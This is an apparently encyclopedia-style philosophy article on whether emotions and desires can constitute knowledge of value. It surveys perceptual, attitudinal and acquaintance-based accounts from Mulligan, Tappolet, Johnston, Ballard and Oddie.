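# Can desires and feelings be knowledge of value?

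## What would it take for a feeling or a desire to be knowledge of value?

Feelings have long had a poor reputation among philosophers who study how people come to know that something is good or bad. The Stoics regarded most emotions as mistaken judgements about what is important, and Kant thought that strong feeling makes people more or less blind. Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, report that the consensus now treats emotions as useful tools for learning what matters. Some philosophers go further and hold that an emotion, or even a desire, can itself be knowledge that something is good or bad.

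A case from *Intentionality, Knowledge and Formal Objects* (Mulligan 2007) helps show what this claim means. Maria sees someone handing out bread to a group of equally needy children, giving some more than others. The injustice of the situation strikes her. She may then become indignant, or she may have "indignation fatigue" and feel no emotion.

Suppose also that Maria wants to step in and judges the sharing unjust. Five things are then going on: she sees the bread change hands, grasps the injustice, feels indignation, wants to intervene, and makes a judgement. Most of these can occur without the others. A second passer-by could see the same bread change hands and notice nothing wrong. A friend who hears about it that evening can judge it unjust without having seen it, and a policeman might want to intervene only because the crowd is blocking the road.

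Mulligan thinks that grasping the injustice is separate from feeling indignation, and he uses Maria's fatigue to support this, since when tired she seems to grasp the injustice without indignation. This is disputed. Someone who thinks that indignation is *how* Maria grasps the injustice might say instead that the tired Maria judges from long experience that this is another unfair scene. The case alone does not settle which view is right.

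### The basic terms

A *value* is a way of being good or bad. Goodness is a general value, and injustice, danger and grace are specific ones. This sense differs from the everyday one, in which "a person's values" are whatever that person cares about.

*Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet 2025) describes an emotion as typically a felt experience, often with a strong motivation, caused by something of concern to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker's fear when a grizzly bear appears on the path. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, has an unpleasant feeling, and is inclined to flee, while the hiker's heart beats faster, eyelids rise, and attention narrows to the bear. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which of these parts are essential. A person who "fears dogs" may feel nothing at the moment, but the debate is mostly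 about episodes in which the person does feel something.

*Affective reaction* is a wider term that covers any felt response for or against something, including displeasure at a car alarm as well as indignation. The *valence* of such a state is its positive or negative character, so liking has positive valence and disliking has negative valence. Surprise is an unusual emotion because in itself it is neither positive nor negative.

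A *desire* is a state of wanting something to be so or wanting to do something. Maria, for example, may want the children to have equal shares, and she may want to step in. Desires differ from beliefs in what has to change when they do not match the world. If Maria believes that the bread has run out and it has not, her belief should change. If she wants equal shares and the shares are unequal, the shares have to change for her desire to be satisfied. Tappolet points out that emotions seem more like beliefs in this respect, because fear of something harmless ought to go away. Desire therefore at first seems a less promising candidate for knowledge than emotion.

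The *formal object* of an emotion is the value that matches its type. Anthony Kenny brought this medieval notion back into the philosophy of emotion in 1963. When someone fears a dog, the dog is the particular object of the fear and danger is its formal object. An emotion is *fitting* when its particular object has the matching value, so fear of the dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous. Desires can be fitting too, though what they have to match is less settled. Goodness is one candidate, but Mulligan pairs the desire to do something with the fact that one ought to do it.

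### What knowledge requires

An emotion can be fitting without being knowledge. Someone who is afraid of every dog will eventually be afraid of a dangerous one. That fear is fitting, but it would be odd to say that the person knew the dog was dangerous.

Deonna and Teroni illustrate the usual conditions on knowledge with the example of a wheelbarrow in a shed. A person can know that the wheelbarrow is in the shed only if it is there. The person must also take it to be there, which philosophers normally describe as believing or judging. Finally, the person must not be right by mere luck. Someone who settles the question by tossing a coin does not know, even if the wheelbarrow is in the shed.

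Philosophers have struggled to say exactly what rules out luck. Many once discussed the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives Bertrand Russell's counterexample of a person who reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. The belief is true, and trusting a clock is reasonable, but the person does not know the time. Nearly everyone accepts some counterexample of this kind, and no repaired definition has won wide acceptance.

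The requirement of belief matters more for feelings and desires. If all knowledge is belief with something added, then Maria's indignation can be knowledge only if it is at least partly a belief. But some philosophers reject this account of knowledge. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that knowledge is basic, and described it as the most general *factive* mental state. A state is factive if one can be in it only when what it is about is so. Seeing that it is raining is factive, unlike believing that it is raining. If there are several factive states, one of them could perhaps be affective. Mulligan claims that "felt" is factive in "Maria felt the injustice of the situation". If the children with less bread had already eaten, so that the sharing was fair, Maria would only have seemed to feel an injustice.

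People also know in different ways. Susan may know that Alyssa is a musician, and she may know Alyssa. Knowing Alyssa is *acquaintance*, direct knowledge of a thing or quality rather than knowledge that something is the case. Coming to know something is also different from the lasting state of knowing that usually follows. Mulligan combines these two distinctions to get four kinds of knowledge, each with an example that involves value.

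| | Episode | Lasting state |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something is so | Maria realises that the sharing is unjust | A week later, Maria still knows that it was unjust |
| Acquaintance | The injustice of the sharing strikes Maria | Sam took a generous man as his model in youth, and has been familiar with generosity ever since |

The example of Sam comes from Mulligan's *On Being Struck By Value* (2009), which suggests that lasting familiarity with a value often comes before particular reactions to it. A flash of indignation is an episode, so if it is knowledge at all, it must be a case of coming to know, and most naturally of becoming acquainted with something. A standing desire for justice, if it is knowledge, would have to be a lasting state of knowing.

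Accounts of acquaintance differ in how demanding they are. For Russell, it was direct awareness of a thing, without inference and without knowledge of any truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* compares it to kicking, since both require an object that exists. But philosophers in this tradition usually apply a severe test. If one could be in the very same state without the object existing, one is not acquainted with it. Because people dream and hallucinate, most have concluded that nobody is acquainted even with a computer on a desk. By the same test, nobody would be acquainted with an injustice in a street.

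Mulligan's requirement is less strict. If a young child glimpses a fat man out of the corner of her eye and he happens to be the President, she has seen the President but has not become acquainted with him. To become acquainted with him, she must see him at different moments as the same man. Similarly, on this account, a person looking at a building can feel its beauty more or less clearly and fully, and recognise it as the same beauty throughout.

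Acquaintance by itself may not count as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as largely a question of terminology, and reserves "knowledge" for the truths that people learn through acquaintance. The choice of terms matters more for feelings, because under that usage someone who thinks that Maria's feeling is knowledge would have to show that it is knowledge *that* the sharing is unjust, which is harder to show.

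If people can know that something is wrong without feeling, why look for knowledge in feeling? *How Emotions Grasp Value* (Kauppinen, 2024) offers an example from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, a former convict to whom a bishop has shown great mercy, steals an orphan boy's only money, knowing that this is wrong. Afterward he lies awake weeping with guilt and shame, and the wrongness of the theft becomes clear to him in a way it was not before. The example is good evidence that emotion can add something to the knowledge that an act is wrong, but weaker evidence that it adds more knowledge. Kauppinen distinguishes knowledge, which has to be secure, from grasp, which has to be clear, and concludes that emotion contributes mainly to understanding.

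### Four claims about feelings and judgements

Much of what philosophers write about feelings and value concerns how feelings affect judgement. There are several claims to be made about this effect, and a writer can easily argue for a modest one and then believe they have established a bold one. Maria's indignation and her judgement that the sharing is unjust can again serve as an example.

The indignation may *cause* the judgement. This is a claim about psychology, and it can be true even if the judgement is silly. A short-tempered man may conclude several times a day that someone has insulted him, and his anger may be the whole explanation.

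The indignation may be *evidence* for the judgement. If Maria is seldom indignant without good cause, a friend who sees her face from across the road has some reason to think something unjust is happening, even if the friend cannot see the bread and feels nothing. Machine-learning methods that infer what people value from their choices between two options also use reactions as evidence.

The indignation may *justify* the judgement, that is, make it reasonable for Maria to hold. Deonna and Teroni discuss two accounts of this. According to externalists, her judgement is justified if the process that led from the feeling to the judgement produces a high proportion of true judgements. According to emotional dogmatists, indignation is an experience of injustice, and it justifies the judgement directly, much as seeing a red apple on the table justifies the judgement that there is one there. Such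 justification can be lost. If a child tells you that you look old, you may not be able to help getting angry, but you aren't justified in judging that the child has offended you when you can see that the remark was a statement of fact.

Finally, the indignation may itself *be* knowledge of the injustice, or *constitute* it. This is the claim at issue, and it does not follow from any of the others. Even emotional dogmatism, as Deonna and Teroni present it, is a view about when the *judgement* is knowledge. Suppose that Maria grows indignant, but a shout distracts her before she forms any opinion. If her indignation was itself knowledge, she already knew that the sharing was unjust, but if it could only justify a judgement, it gave her no such knowledge, because she had not yet made one.

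We can make the same four claims about desire. Wanting to step in might cause Maria to judge that the sharing is unjust, since people often find reasons for what they already want to do. It might also be evidence for that judgement, or justify it. The boldest claim is that, in wanting to step in, she already knows that doing so would be good.

Mulligan gives the bold claim a precise form in order to attack it. A person affectively knows that it is valuable that *p* if and only if

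1. it is valuable that *p*, and
2. the person appropriately favours *p*.

Replacing "favours" with "desires" gives the corresponding claim about desire. Both claims follow the pattern of the old definition of knowledge, on which a person knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true and the person justifiably believes it. They also seem to share its weakness. If a normally reliable neighbour warns you about a dog that he has confused with another one, and by coincidence this dog bites too, your fear is fitting and you had good grounds for it, but you were right by luck. A defender of the bold claim must either define "appropriately" strictly enough to exclude such cases or add a further condition. Mulligan objects instead that emotions and desires are reactions, which can go wrong, while knowledge is not a reaction and cannot go wrong.

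### Who has held what

There are four main answers to the question of how people know values, and nothing prevents a philosopher from accepting more than one.

G. E. Moore sometimes held that people have intuitive knowledge of value, but he did not say what kind of mental state this intuition is. Later English intuitionists mostly treated it as an unemotional, intellectual insight, and Michael Huemer has recently revived a view of this type.

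On the perceptual view, people are aware of values in much the way they are aware of shapes or pine trees. Sarah McGrath has recently defended this view about moral wrongness. Mulligan objects that people have no sense organ for value. He also thinks that neither perception nor intellect can explain how grasping value moves people to act.

*Affect* is the answer with the longest relevant history. In the 1720s Francis Hutcheson argued that people have a moral sense, which Mulligan takes to have been a form of approval and disapproval. David Hume wrote similarly that what is fair or generous "takes possession of the heart", but he also thought that value depends on human sentiment, so he doesn't clearly support the view that feelings can be knowledge. In 1889 Franz Brentano traced knowledge of the good to love that a person experiences as correct. His student Alexius Meinong held that feelings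 present values to the mind, much as perceptions present colours.

Max Scheler (1913–1916) made the feeling of values central to ethics, and both sides of the present debate can cite him in support. *Feeling in Values* (Velázquez 2022) connects him with the idea that emotions are a kind of value perception. Mulligan places him among those who separate the feeling of a value from the emotion that responds to it. Scheler's contemporary Adolf Reinach had accused Hutcheson of confusing the two. Among living philosophers, Mark Johnston has argued that affect can disclose value, and Christine Tappolet has argued that emotions can.

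Meinong thought desire has a role too, which is to present what ought to be. Graham Oddie's 2005 book is the main recent defence of the view that desires can be knowledge of value.

All four answers assume that there is some value to know. Mulligan states this assumption openly, and says that if nothing has value, people never experience value and at most have experiences *as of* value. In that case, neither Maria's indignation nor anybody's intellectual insight is knowledge of injustice. Mulligan later calls the assumption large and controversial and does not try to prove it.

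It does not require values to be independent of people, however. Deonna and Teroni compare a parent's pride at a daughter's graduation with a reader's indignation at the news that a father has beaten his toddler. Whether the pride is fitting seems to depend on the parent's attachment to the daughter, while the indignation seems fitting whether or not the reader cares about justice. Philosophers disagree about which case is the better model for value in general, but even the parent can be mistaken, for instance by taking pride in a degree the daughter never finished.

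## How could an emotion be an experience of value?

If Maria's indignation is knowledge of an injustice, the feeling must make her aware of the injustice itself. Most philosophers who think feelings do this compare feeling with sight. On their view, people feel danger, injustice and beauty in much the same way as they see colours and shapes.

### Affect as a disclosure of value

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) argues that a person who lacks the appropriate feeling for something misses the specific ways it is appealing or repellent. He is mainly interested in values too specific to have names, such as the particular way a cellist's tone is ravishing. He thinks nobody knows much about such a value unless it has moved them, just as nobody knows much about cherry red without having seen it. The feeling need not be strong, since a cool appraisal may be the right response to something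 only mildly charming.

Johnston's main argument concerns what makes an action intelligible to the person doing it. Suppose a man often has a strong urge to turn doorknobs counterclockwise, though he has no wish to open doors and doesn't like the feel of the knobs. He may act on the urge, but he will wonder why he is doing it. Someone taken with a piece of music does not wonder why she wants to go on listening. Johnston compares the man to a clairvoyant who suddenly acquires convictions about what is happening in the next room, without any images or sounds. The clairvoyant would find these convictions baffling until he had checked some of them. A person who hears the same events through the wall is not baffled, because hearing discloses what is going on. Johnston concludes that feeling makes desires intelligible in the way that hearing makes beliefs intelligible, by disclosing something.

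Johnston rejects three other explanations of why the man in the doorknob case is puzzled by his urge. The first is that the man doesn't judge turning knobs to be worthwhile. But a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time can sincerely judge the course worthwhile and still find his own performance hollow. The second is that the urge involves no discomfort or relief. Adding these would only make it resemble a compulsion to wash one's hands, which Johnston imagines to be just as strange from the inside. The third is that the man doesn't want to have the urge, but a chess addict who wishes he could stop still understands very well why he plays.

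These cases make it plausible that feeling is a separate source of intelligibility. They are weaker evidence that feeling discloses real value, because people can be captivated by something worthless. Johnston concedes that a corrupted person might be happily absorbed in running a concentration camp. He also considers the worry that an illusion of value can move people just as well as real value, and replies that the same reasoning would lead to scepticism about sight. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that feeling *could* disclose value, not how often it does.

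Johnston's main opponent is the projectivist, who thinks the world contains no such values and that people project their feelings onto it. A projectivist would say that our ancestors happened to feel revulsion at rotting carcasses, that this protected them from infection, and that the carcasses merely came to seem disgusting. Johnston answers that the carcasses may simply be disgusting, and that our ancestors survived because they were attuned to this. Evolution does not seem to favour either account. The projectivist's account needs fewer properties, but Johnston thinks that if we admitted only what causal explanation requires, we would have to reject far too much else.

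Johnston sets emotions aside, which matters when citing him in support of the idea that *emotions* are experiences of value. In his view, they typically arise after something has already attracted or repelled a person. Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, agrees that affect discloses value but thinks Johnston's account fails because of the theory of perception behind it. Vanello argues that a better account should explain why a person without the feeling would miss something about the value, and why the feeling makes both judgements and motives intelligible. It should also allow for the fact that, unlike with sight, people can distinguish their feeling from the value of the thing they feel it about.

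### Emotions as perceptions

Tappolet extends the comparison with sight to emotions. According to her *perceptual theory*, emotions are experiences of their objects as good or bad, much as sight presents things as red. Suppose that Sam sees a dog with big teeth behaving erratically and becomes afraid. An emotion's *cognitive basis* is the perception, memory or thought that gives it an object, which in this case is Sam's seeing the dog. On the perceptual theory, his fear then presents the dog as dangerous. He may go on to judge that the dog is dangerous, but he may also run away before he judges anything.

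Judging that a dog is dangerous requires the concept of danger, but on Tappolet's version of the theory, fearing it does not. A toddler who could not yet think "that animal is dangerous" can still be afraid of the dog, and the fear presents it as dangerous. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, points out that many perceptual theorists think people acquire their value concepts from emotional experience, so they can hardly make emotions depend on those concepts. Ballard also stresses that Sam's fear is his way of perceiving the danger, not a result of having already perceived it. Mulligan, by contrast, thinks that Maria grasps the injustice before she becomes indignant.

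Tappolet's main argument is that emotions and sensory perceptions have a great deal in common. *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* (Kurth, Crosby and Basse, 2018), a review of her book *Emotions, Values, and Agency*, lists the parallels. There is something it is like to be afraid, just as there is something it is like to see blue. We cannot decide to fear a dog any more than we can decide to see the sky as blue. Things in the world cause both emotions and perceptions, and both can be incorrect, as when people are amused by something that isn't funny.

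Some of these parallels prove little by themselves. A headache also has a felt character and does not come and go at will, but it isn't obviously a perception of anything outside the head. The theory needs evidence that an emotion presents its object as being a certain way, and the best evidence comes from emotions that persist against a person's better judgement. Someone may know that a house spider is harmless and still be afraid of it. If the fear were a judgement that the spider is dangerous, this person would hold two contradictory judgements at once, which doesn't seem to be what is happening. The case seems more like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length continue to look unequal to people who have measured them. The perceptual theory explains both cases in the same way, as experiences that present something as true when the person knows it is false.

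There are also differences, which Tappolet acknowledges. Kurth and colleagues mention the following:

- Sam can be afraid of the dog only if he sees, hears, remembers or imagines it, whereas seeing the dog does not depend on another mental state in this way.
- Emotions usually have positive or negative valence and are closely tied to motivation.
- Fear brings a cascade of bodily changes that does not occur when someone simply sees a clock.
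- People who try to attend to their experience of blue tend to find only the blue thing, but they can attend to their fear as well as to the dog.

Tappolet argues that motivation is not essential to fear, using Kendall Walton's example of Charles, who seems terrified of a green slime in a horror film but makes no attempt to leave. She thinks Charles feels fear without any desire to escape. The example is open to dispute, because Walton took such responses to fiction to be part of a game of make-believe and not real fear. Her more general reply is that the differences between emotion and sense perception seem troubling only to people who model all perception on the senses. She prefers to count any open awareness of things and their qualities as perception. This protects the theory, but the more broadly perception is defined, the less a likeness to sight supports the claim that emotions are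 perceptions.

### The attitudinal theory

Deonna and Teroni defend a rival view, the *attitudinal theory*, which explains many of the same facts. On the perceptual theory, Sam's fear *represents* the dog as dangerous, in the sense that the fear is accurate only if the dog is dangerous. On the attitudinal theory, fear is a special attitude to the dog that is correct when the dog is dangerous but does not itself represent the dog as dangerous.

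The usual comparison is with belief. The belief that grass is green is about grass and its colour. It is correct only if it is true, but truth is not part of what the person believes, and a child can have this belief without having any idea of truth. In the same way, Sam's fear is about the dog, and whether the fear is correct depends on whether the dog is dangerous. The attitudinal theory treats different emotions as different ways of engaging with things, such as preparing to avoid them in fear or to attack them in anger. It can therefore also account for someone who is afraid of a harmless spider, because that person has an attitude that is fitting only towards dangerous things and knows that the spider is not dangerous.

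Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, argues that the comparison with belief does not establish the attitudinal theory. The comparison shows that fearing the dog is different from fearing *that the dog is dangerous*, which perceptual theorists never denied. They claim that fearing the dog consists in *representing it as dangerous*, for example by perceiving it that way. So danger can be missing from a plain description of what Sam fears and still be part of a philosophical analysis of what his fear is.

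According to Grzankowski, the most popular quick argument for the perceptual side is no better. The argument is that an emotion can get things right or wrong, so it must represent things as being some way. But some things can be appropriate or inappropriate without representing a value. For example, it is appropriate to take an umbrella when it rains, but taking an umbrella does not represent anything as prudent.

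Grzankowski suggests that experiments might help show whether emotions represent values. Desert ants keep a running total of their distance and direction from the nest. If something throws an ant off course, it walks to where the nest should be and then searches in widening loops until it finds it. A good explanation is that the ant has an inner stand-in for the nest, which it can use when the nest is not there. By contrast, the gear behind a watch's minute hand is designed to move in step with the hand, but the watch does not use the gear as a stand-in for anything. If emotions represent values, people should have a stand-in for danger that other mental processes can use even when nothing dangerous is present. Grzankowski does not say which theory such experiments would favour, and he admits that they would be hard to devise.

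The outcome would matter for whether emotions can be knowledge. If Sam's fear represents the dog as dangerous, he could know that the dog is dangerous by being afraid. If his fear is an attitude that merely fits dangerous things, it may still be a way of experiencing danger, as Deonna and Teroni think, but it is harder to say what he knows about the dog through the fear alone.

### A reliable sign or a seeming

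If emotions are experiences of value, why would that make it reasonable to trust them? *Intellect vs. Affect* observes that philosophers who favour the comparison with perception most commonly appeal to the way an experience presents something as being the case, to its reliability, or to both. An emotional dogmatist would say that Sam's fear makes the danger seem present to him, while an externalist would ask whether this sort of fear is a reliable sign of danger.

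Deonna and Teroni illustrate the difference with an irascible man who gets angry at a colleague's remark and judges that the colleague has insulted him. His anger is a poor sign of an insult, because he gets angry at nearly everything. An externalist will therefore say that his judgement is unjustified, even if the colleague did mean the remark as an insult.

For the dogmatist, whether the man's anger justifies his judgement depends on what he knows about himself. If he goes to weekly anger management classes because he knows he is irascible, he has a reason to distrust his anger, and it no longer justifies the judgement. But if he has never noticed his temper and angrily refuses to attend classes, the insult seems real to him and he is aware of no reason for doubt, so a simple dogmatism implies that he is justified. Many people will find this hard to accept, since it leaves the man who knows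 his faults less justified than the one who has never noticed them. A dogmatist could add that an unreliable temper removes the justification whether or not the man is aware of it, but Deonna and Teroni note that it is unclear whether dogmatists can say this without becoming externalists.

Externalists have their own difficulty because they must decide which process has to be reliable. The man's anger may be a poor guide to insults in general but a good guide to insults from one colleague who really does despise him, so whether his judgement is justified depends on how the process is described. Deonna and Teroni raise the same problem about fear, whose reliability might differ between threats in general, threats at night, and threats at night in one neighbourhood.

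They suggest combining elements of both accounts. People who judge value well usually monitor their emotions and withhold judgement when they know they are tired or easily offended. An emotion might then be a reliable guide partly because the person takes account of such things. This seems to describe sensible people accurately, although it attributes some of the reliability to the person's monitoring rather than to the emotion itself.

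The externalist account also relies less on the perceptual theory. If a twinge in the knee reliably accompanied insults, it would serve just as well as anger, but nobody would call it an experience of the insult. Only the dogmatist's account depends on the idea that anger makes an offence seem present.

### Can a perception be irrational?

Michael Brady objected in 2011 that people call some emotions irrational but don't say this of visual experiences. Fearing a house spider that one judges harmless is irrational, but seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal when one knows they are equal is not. Brady's explanation was that there are reasons for and against emotions, while it makes little sense to speak of reasons for seeing something in a particular way. If he is right, fear that conflicts with judgment counts against the perceptual theory, although it was also the best support for it.

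Tappolet replies that emotions are easier to change than sensory systems. People can get over a fear of flying, whereas no amount of practice makes the lines look equal. Calling the fear irrational makes sense because people have some hope of getting rid of it. This explains why the criticism is useful, but it does not clearly explain why the criticism is *true*, since people can also improve their posture and we don't call bad posture irrational.

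Milona's *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* gives a more thorough reply. It begins with Adrian, who stands at the edge of a cliff where a stable glass floor extends over the drop. He knows the floor is safe but is intensely afraid, and he steps onto it anyway. Milona thinks Adrian is not open to criticism, because stepping off a high cliff is usually fatal when there seems to be only air below, and a healthy capacity for fear responds to this. Similarly, hearing a ventriloquist's puppet "speak" is a sign that a person's hearing and sight are working normally. A café in Toronto serves chocolate ice cream made to look like faeces, and a customer who knows what it is and still feels some disgust is also responding as people normally should.

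By contrast, a person who keeps believing something while recognising decisive evidence against it is always open to criticism. Milona therefore argues that emotions are more like visual experiences than beliefs in this respect.

Milona accepts that people ordinarily give reasons for emotions, but thinks that these are really reasons for something else. If Jake has a reason to be at work this evening, it must really be a reason to go there, or to intend to go, because being in a place is not itself a response to reasons, and even a coffee mug can be there. Similarly, if a girl gets through the school play without missing a line, her father has a reason to admire her performance. On Milona's account, this is a reason for him to intend to focus on her not missing a line as grounds for admiration. Seeing something can have reasons of this kind too. A reason to see the Grand Canyon is really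 a reason to intend to go and look at it.

The reply works well for Adrian. It works less well for the spider, since fear of a harmless house spider may well come from a badly adjusted capacity for fear. Milona can say that something is wrong with the capacity, as with an oversensitive smoke alarm, but this is a weaker criticism than the ordinary one that the frightened person is being irrational. Milona also discusses a basketball coach who gets angry with a player for missing a shot because the coach has concluded, on poor grounds, that the player did not care enough about winning. A defender of the perceptual theory could place the fault in the coach's belief rather than in the anger. Whether that is enough depends on whether emotions are responses to reasons, which is the main issue in the dispute about reactions and knowledge.

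### Why this feeling for that value?

Ballard's objection starts from a different question. If disgust represents things as foul, why does it represent foulness and not, say, beauty? Among perceptual theorists, he finds, only Jesse Prinz has tried to explain this. In his early work, Prinz held that an emotion represents whatever it reliably occurs with and has the function of detecting. Each emotion detects its object by registering a characteristic pattern of bodily changes. Prinz compared emotions to the beeps of a car's radar detector, which represent police radar because radar sets them off and the device exists to detect it.

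A beep is an arbitrary sign, since a different sound would have done just as well. Ballard thinks the feeling of disgust, by contrast, is naturally suited to foul things. To support this, he imagines a creature in whom the feelings of disgust and awe are swapped. When it looks at a mountain range, it feels what we feel when we are revolted. But its feeling represents the mountains as beautiful, and it takes photographs and calls its friends over to look, as we do. Ballard finds this creature deeply incongruous, but if feelings were arbitrary signs, it should seem no stranger than we do.

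The fact that disgust makes people avoid foul things doesn't explain why it suits them, because the creature already behaves appropriately towards beautiful things and its disgust still doesn't suit them. One could object that such a creature is impossible because disgust is partly an impulse to get away. Ballard replies that feeling and motivation can occur without each other. A reader can pity Anna Karenina without any impulse to help her, and a chain smoker can reach for a fiftieth cigarette while expecting no pleasure from it.

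He argues from this that the perceptual theory, if true, should explain the natural link between a feeling and its value. The explanation must come either from the features that make the emotion represent that value or from some other feature. Motivation was the most promising other feature, and it does not explain the link. The features that make an emotion represent a value, at least on Prinz's account, leave the link arbitrary. He concludes that the perceptual theory is false unless someone can give a better account of how emotions represent values.

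Ballard himself suggests that a better account might treat emotions as *icons* of value. An icon is a sign that resembles what it stands for, as a map reproduces the layout of a place or "quack" sounds like a duck. The way an emotion feels would then reproduce some feature of the value itself. He admits that nobody has yet said what the resemblance is or how the mind uses it. It is hard to see what the feeling of fear could have in common with the danger of thin ice.

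A perceptual theorist might also question whether the link is as natural as it seems. People have felt disgust at foul things all their lives. Any pairing that familiar would seem natural, and a different one would seem wrong, as a green stop light would to a driver. This reply is most plausible when both feelings are unpleasant. Ballard finds it incongruous for a feeling of humiliation to represent danger, but that might be habit. The reply is less plausible when an unpleasant feeling stands for something good, and there the objection still has considerable force.

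### Pleasure and pain without representation

The perceptual theory faces Ballard's question because it treats emotions as representing values. In *Accounting For Tastes*, Berinstein (2025) tries to explain how affect can matter to knowledge without representing anything. She focuses on the pleasant or unpleasant side of perception, as in the smell of garbage, the pain of a stubbed toe and the taste of chocolate.

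Berinstein considers two existing accounts of pleasure and pain. According to *evaluativism*, a pain represents something as bad, and its unpleasantness is part of what it represents. According to an attitudinal account, the unpleasantness lies in the person's attitude, which cannot be true or false and so gives the person no direct information about the world. Berinstein thinks that both accounts face objections of principle. She proposes that pleasure and pain reveal real relations between things and the people who perceive them, such as garbage being bad for the person smelling it or sunshine being good for the person enjoying it. In describing her research, she says that perceiving value is a matter of being affected well or badly by objects, without needing to ascribe any value to them. Her proposal is also meant to explain how people and animals act on what they perceive without making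 an inference, and why pain is itself bad for whoever is in it.

On her account, an unpleasant feeling is part of how the bad thing affects the person. The feeling does not stand for anything, so her account avoids the question of why it should stand for something bad. The resulting awareness is closer to acquaintance with a value than to knowledge that something is the case.

The difficulty is that harmful things can be pleasant. Lead acetate, for example, is poisonous but tastes sweet. When criticising another philosopher's account of perception, Berinstein treats it as implausible that a faultless painful experience could relate someone to a benefit, or a faultless pleasant one to a harm. So she seems to need either to find a fault in the experience of tasting lead acetate or to separate the sweetness, which is good for the taster, from the poison, which is not. Her examples also mostly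 involve things that act on the perceiver's own body. The unequal sharing of bread does not harm Maria, so her indignation cannot reveal its injustice simply by being a way in which the sharing is bad for *her*.

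## How could a desire be an experience of value?

Johnston thinks that feelings disclose value and so make people's desires intelligible to them. Dennis Stampe had proposed more simply in 1987 that a desire is itself an experience of value. On this view, Maria's wanting the children to have equal shares is the same thing as equal shares seeming good to her. Graham Oddie has developed the idea furthest. McCormack (2023) calls it "perceptualism" and contrasts it with the view that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do.

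### Why wanting something seems to give a reason

If a man wants to hear a concert and believes the eight o'clock bus will get him there, he has a reason to catch the bus. On the standard account of reasons, the desire and the belief are enough to give him that reason, and he does not have to show that the concert is worth hearing. Stampe asked what desires would have to be like for this account to be right.

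Many philosophers think a desire is just a disposition to act. On Robert Stalnaker's version, people desire something when they are inclined to do whatever would help make it happen if their beliefs were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Stampe. A nervous tennis player does not want to double-fault, but he believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so, and his nerves then dispose him to serve that way.

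In 1993, Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but sees nothing good in doing so. Oddie retells the story in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, edited by Lauria and Deonna (2017), with a demon who has planted a chip in the brain of "Radioman". Radioman dislikes the noise, would be just as happy if radios did not exist, and has tried to stop. He says he doesn't want the radios on, and he seems to have no more reason to turn them on than an anxious person has to blush. "Radiowoman" turns on just as many radios, but it seems good to her that they are on, and she feels satisfied when she hears them. Given how things seem to her, it makes sense for her to turn them on.

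Stampe concluded that "desire is a kind of perception", in which the thing wanted seems good. This would explain why a desire can give someone a reason without relying on a judgement, much as seeing rain gives someone a reason to believe that it is raining.

Oddie thinks Stampe's conclusion needs a qualification, because a desire gives a reason only under certain conditions. If the demon also gave Radiowoman her desire, and she finds this out, she is like someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines. The radios may still appeal to her, but their appeal is no longer a reason to think there is anything good about turning them on. And if nothing has value, a desire may give only the illusion of a reason.

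Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker object that seeing some good in turning on radios would not make Radioman any easier to understand, because that evaluation would itself be baffling. They suggest that he lacks a wider set of dispositions, such as a tendency to make long-term plans. Lauria and Deonna respond that an action can be odd and still be justified from the agent's point of view, and they doubt that a *policy* of turning on radios would be any less puzzling. I think their response is right about Radiowoman, but her case shows only that *some* desires involve an appearance of value, while perceptualism claims that all desires do.

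### Desires as evidence

Oddie (2005), in *Value, Reality, and Desire*, argues that desires are the experiences through which people can know values by acquaintance. On this view, to want something is for it to appear good in some way, to be averse to it is for it to appear bad, and to be indifferent to it is for it to appear neither. These appearances, or *value-seemings*, are not beliefs. Something can seem good to a person who does not believe it is good, just as a white rose can look pink to someone who knows she is wearing rose-tinted glasses.

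In his chapter for Lauria and Deonna, Oddie explains why a theory of value needs such seemings. Purely formal principles tell us very little. Even someone who thinks that nothing is better than anything else can accept that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. To support a claim such as "pleasure is better than pain", we need data, and the way things seem is usually evidence of how they are, though further information can cancel it. The data cannot just be more beliefs about value, since those would need support in turn. Desires meet this requirement, because people can want things they don't believe to be good. Oddie admits that the argument is not decisive, since some emotions would meet the requirement too.

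This claim is about justification, and it doesn't follow that a desire can *be* knowledge. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Oddie goes further in his 2005 book and holds that correctly seeing something as good is knowing that it is good. He also says that experiences of value are necessary but not sufficient for knowledge of value. An accurate desire might be accurate by luck. If the demon had made Radiowoman want to give to charity instead, her desire might match a real value, but she would hardly know it. Oddie thinks that values affect people causally and that experiences of value can be "appropriately responsive" to them. This suggests that her desire falls short of knowledge because it responds only to the demon.

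### Why grasping a value moves people

It seems odd to say, "It's good, but I have no desire for it," but not, "It's good, but *he* has no desire for it." Oddie's explanation is that people characteristically base their beliefs about what is good on their own experiences of goodness, which are desires. A listener therefore expects a speaker who calls something good to want it. But a person can believe that something is good without wanting it, for example by taking the word of a trusted critic, just as a person can learn from a friend that a rose is red without seeing it.

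This also bears on an old puzzle about why knowledge of value moves people to act. Oddie doesn't find it very puzzling when someone judges a thing good but isn't moved by it, since this often happens. It would be much stranger if people were directly acquainted with goodness and systematically indifferent to it, which cannot happen if the acquaintance is itself a desire.

Oddie earlier offered a quicker argument. When he wants something, it appears to him to need pursuing. The good just is what needs pursuing, so what he wants appears good to him. He now rejects this inference. The morning star appears to be the brightest body in the morning sky, and that body is also the brightest in the evening sky, but it does not follow that the star *appears* to be the brightest in the evening sky.

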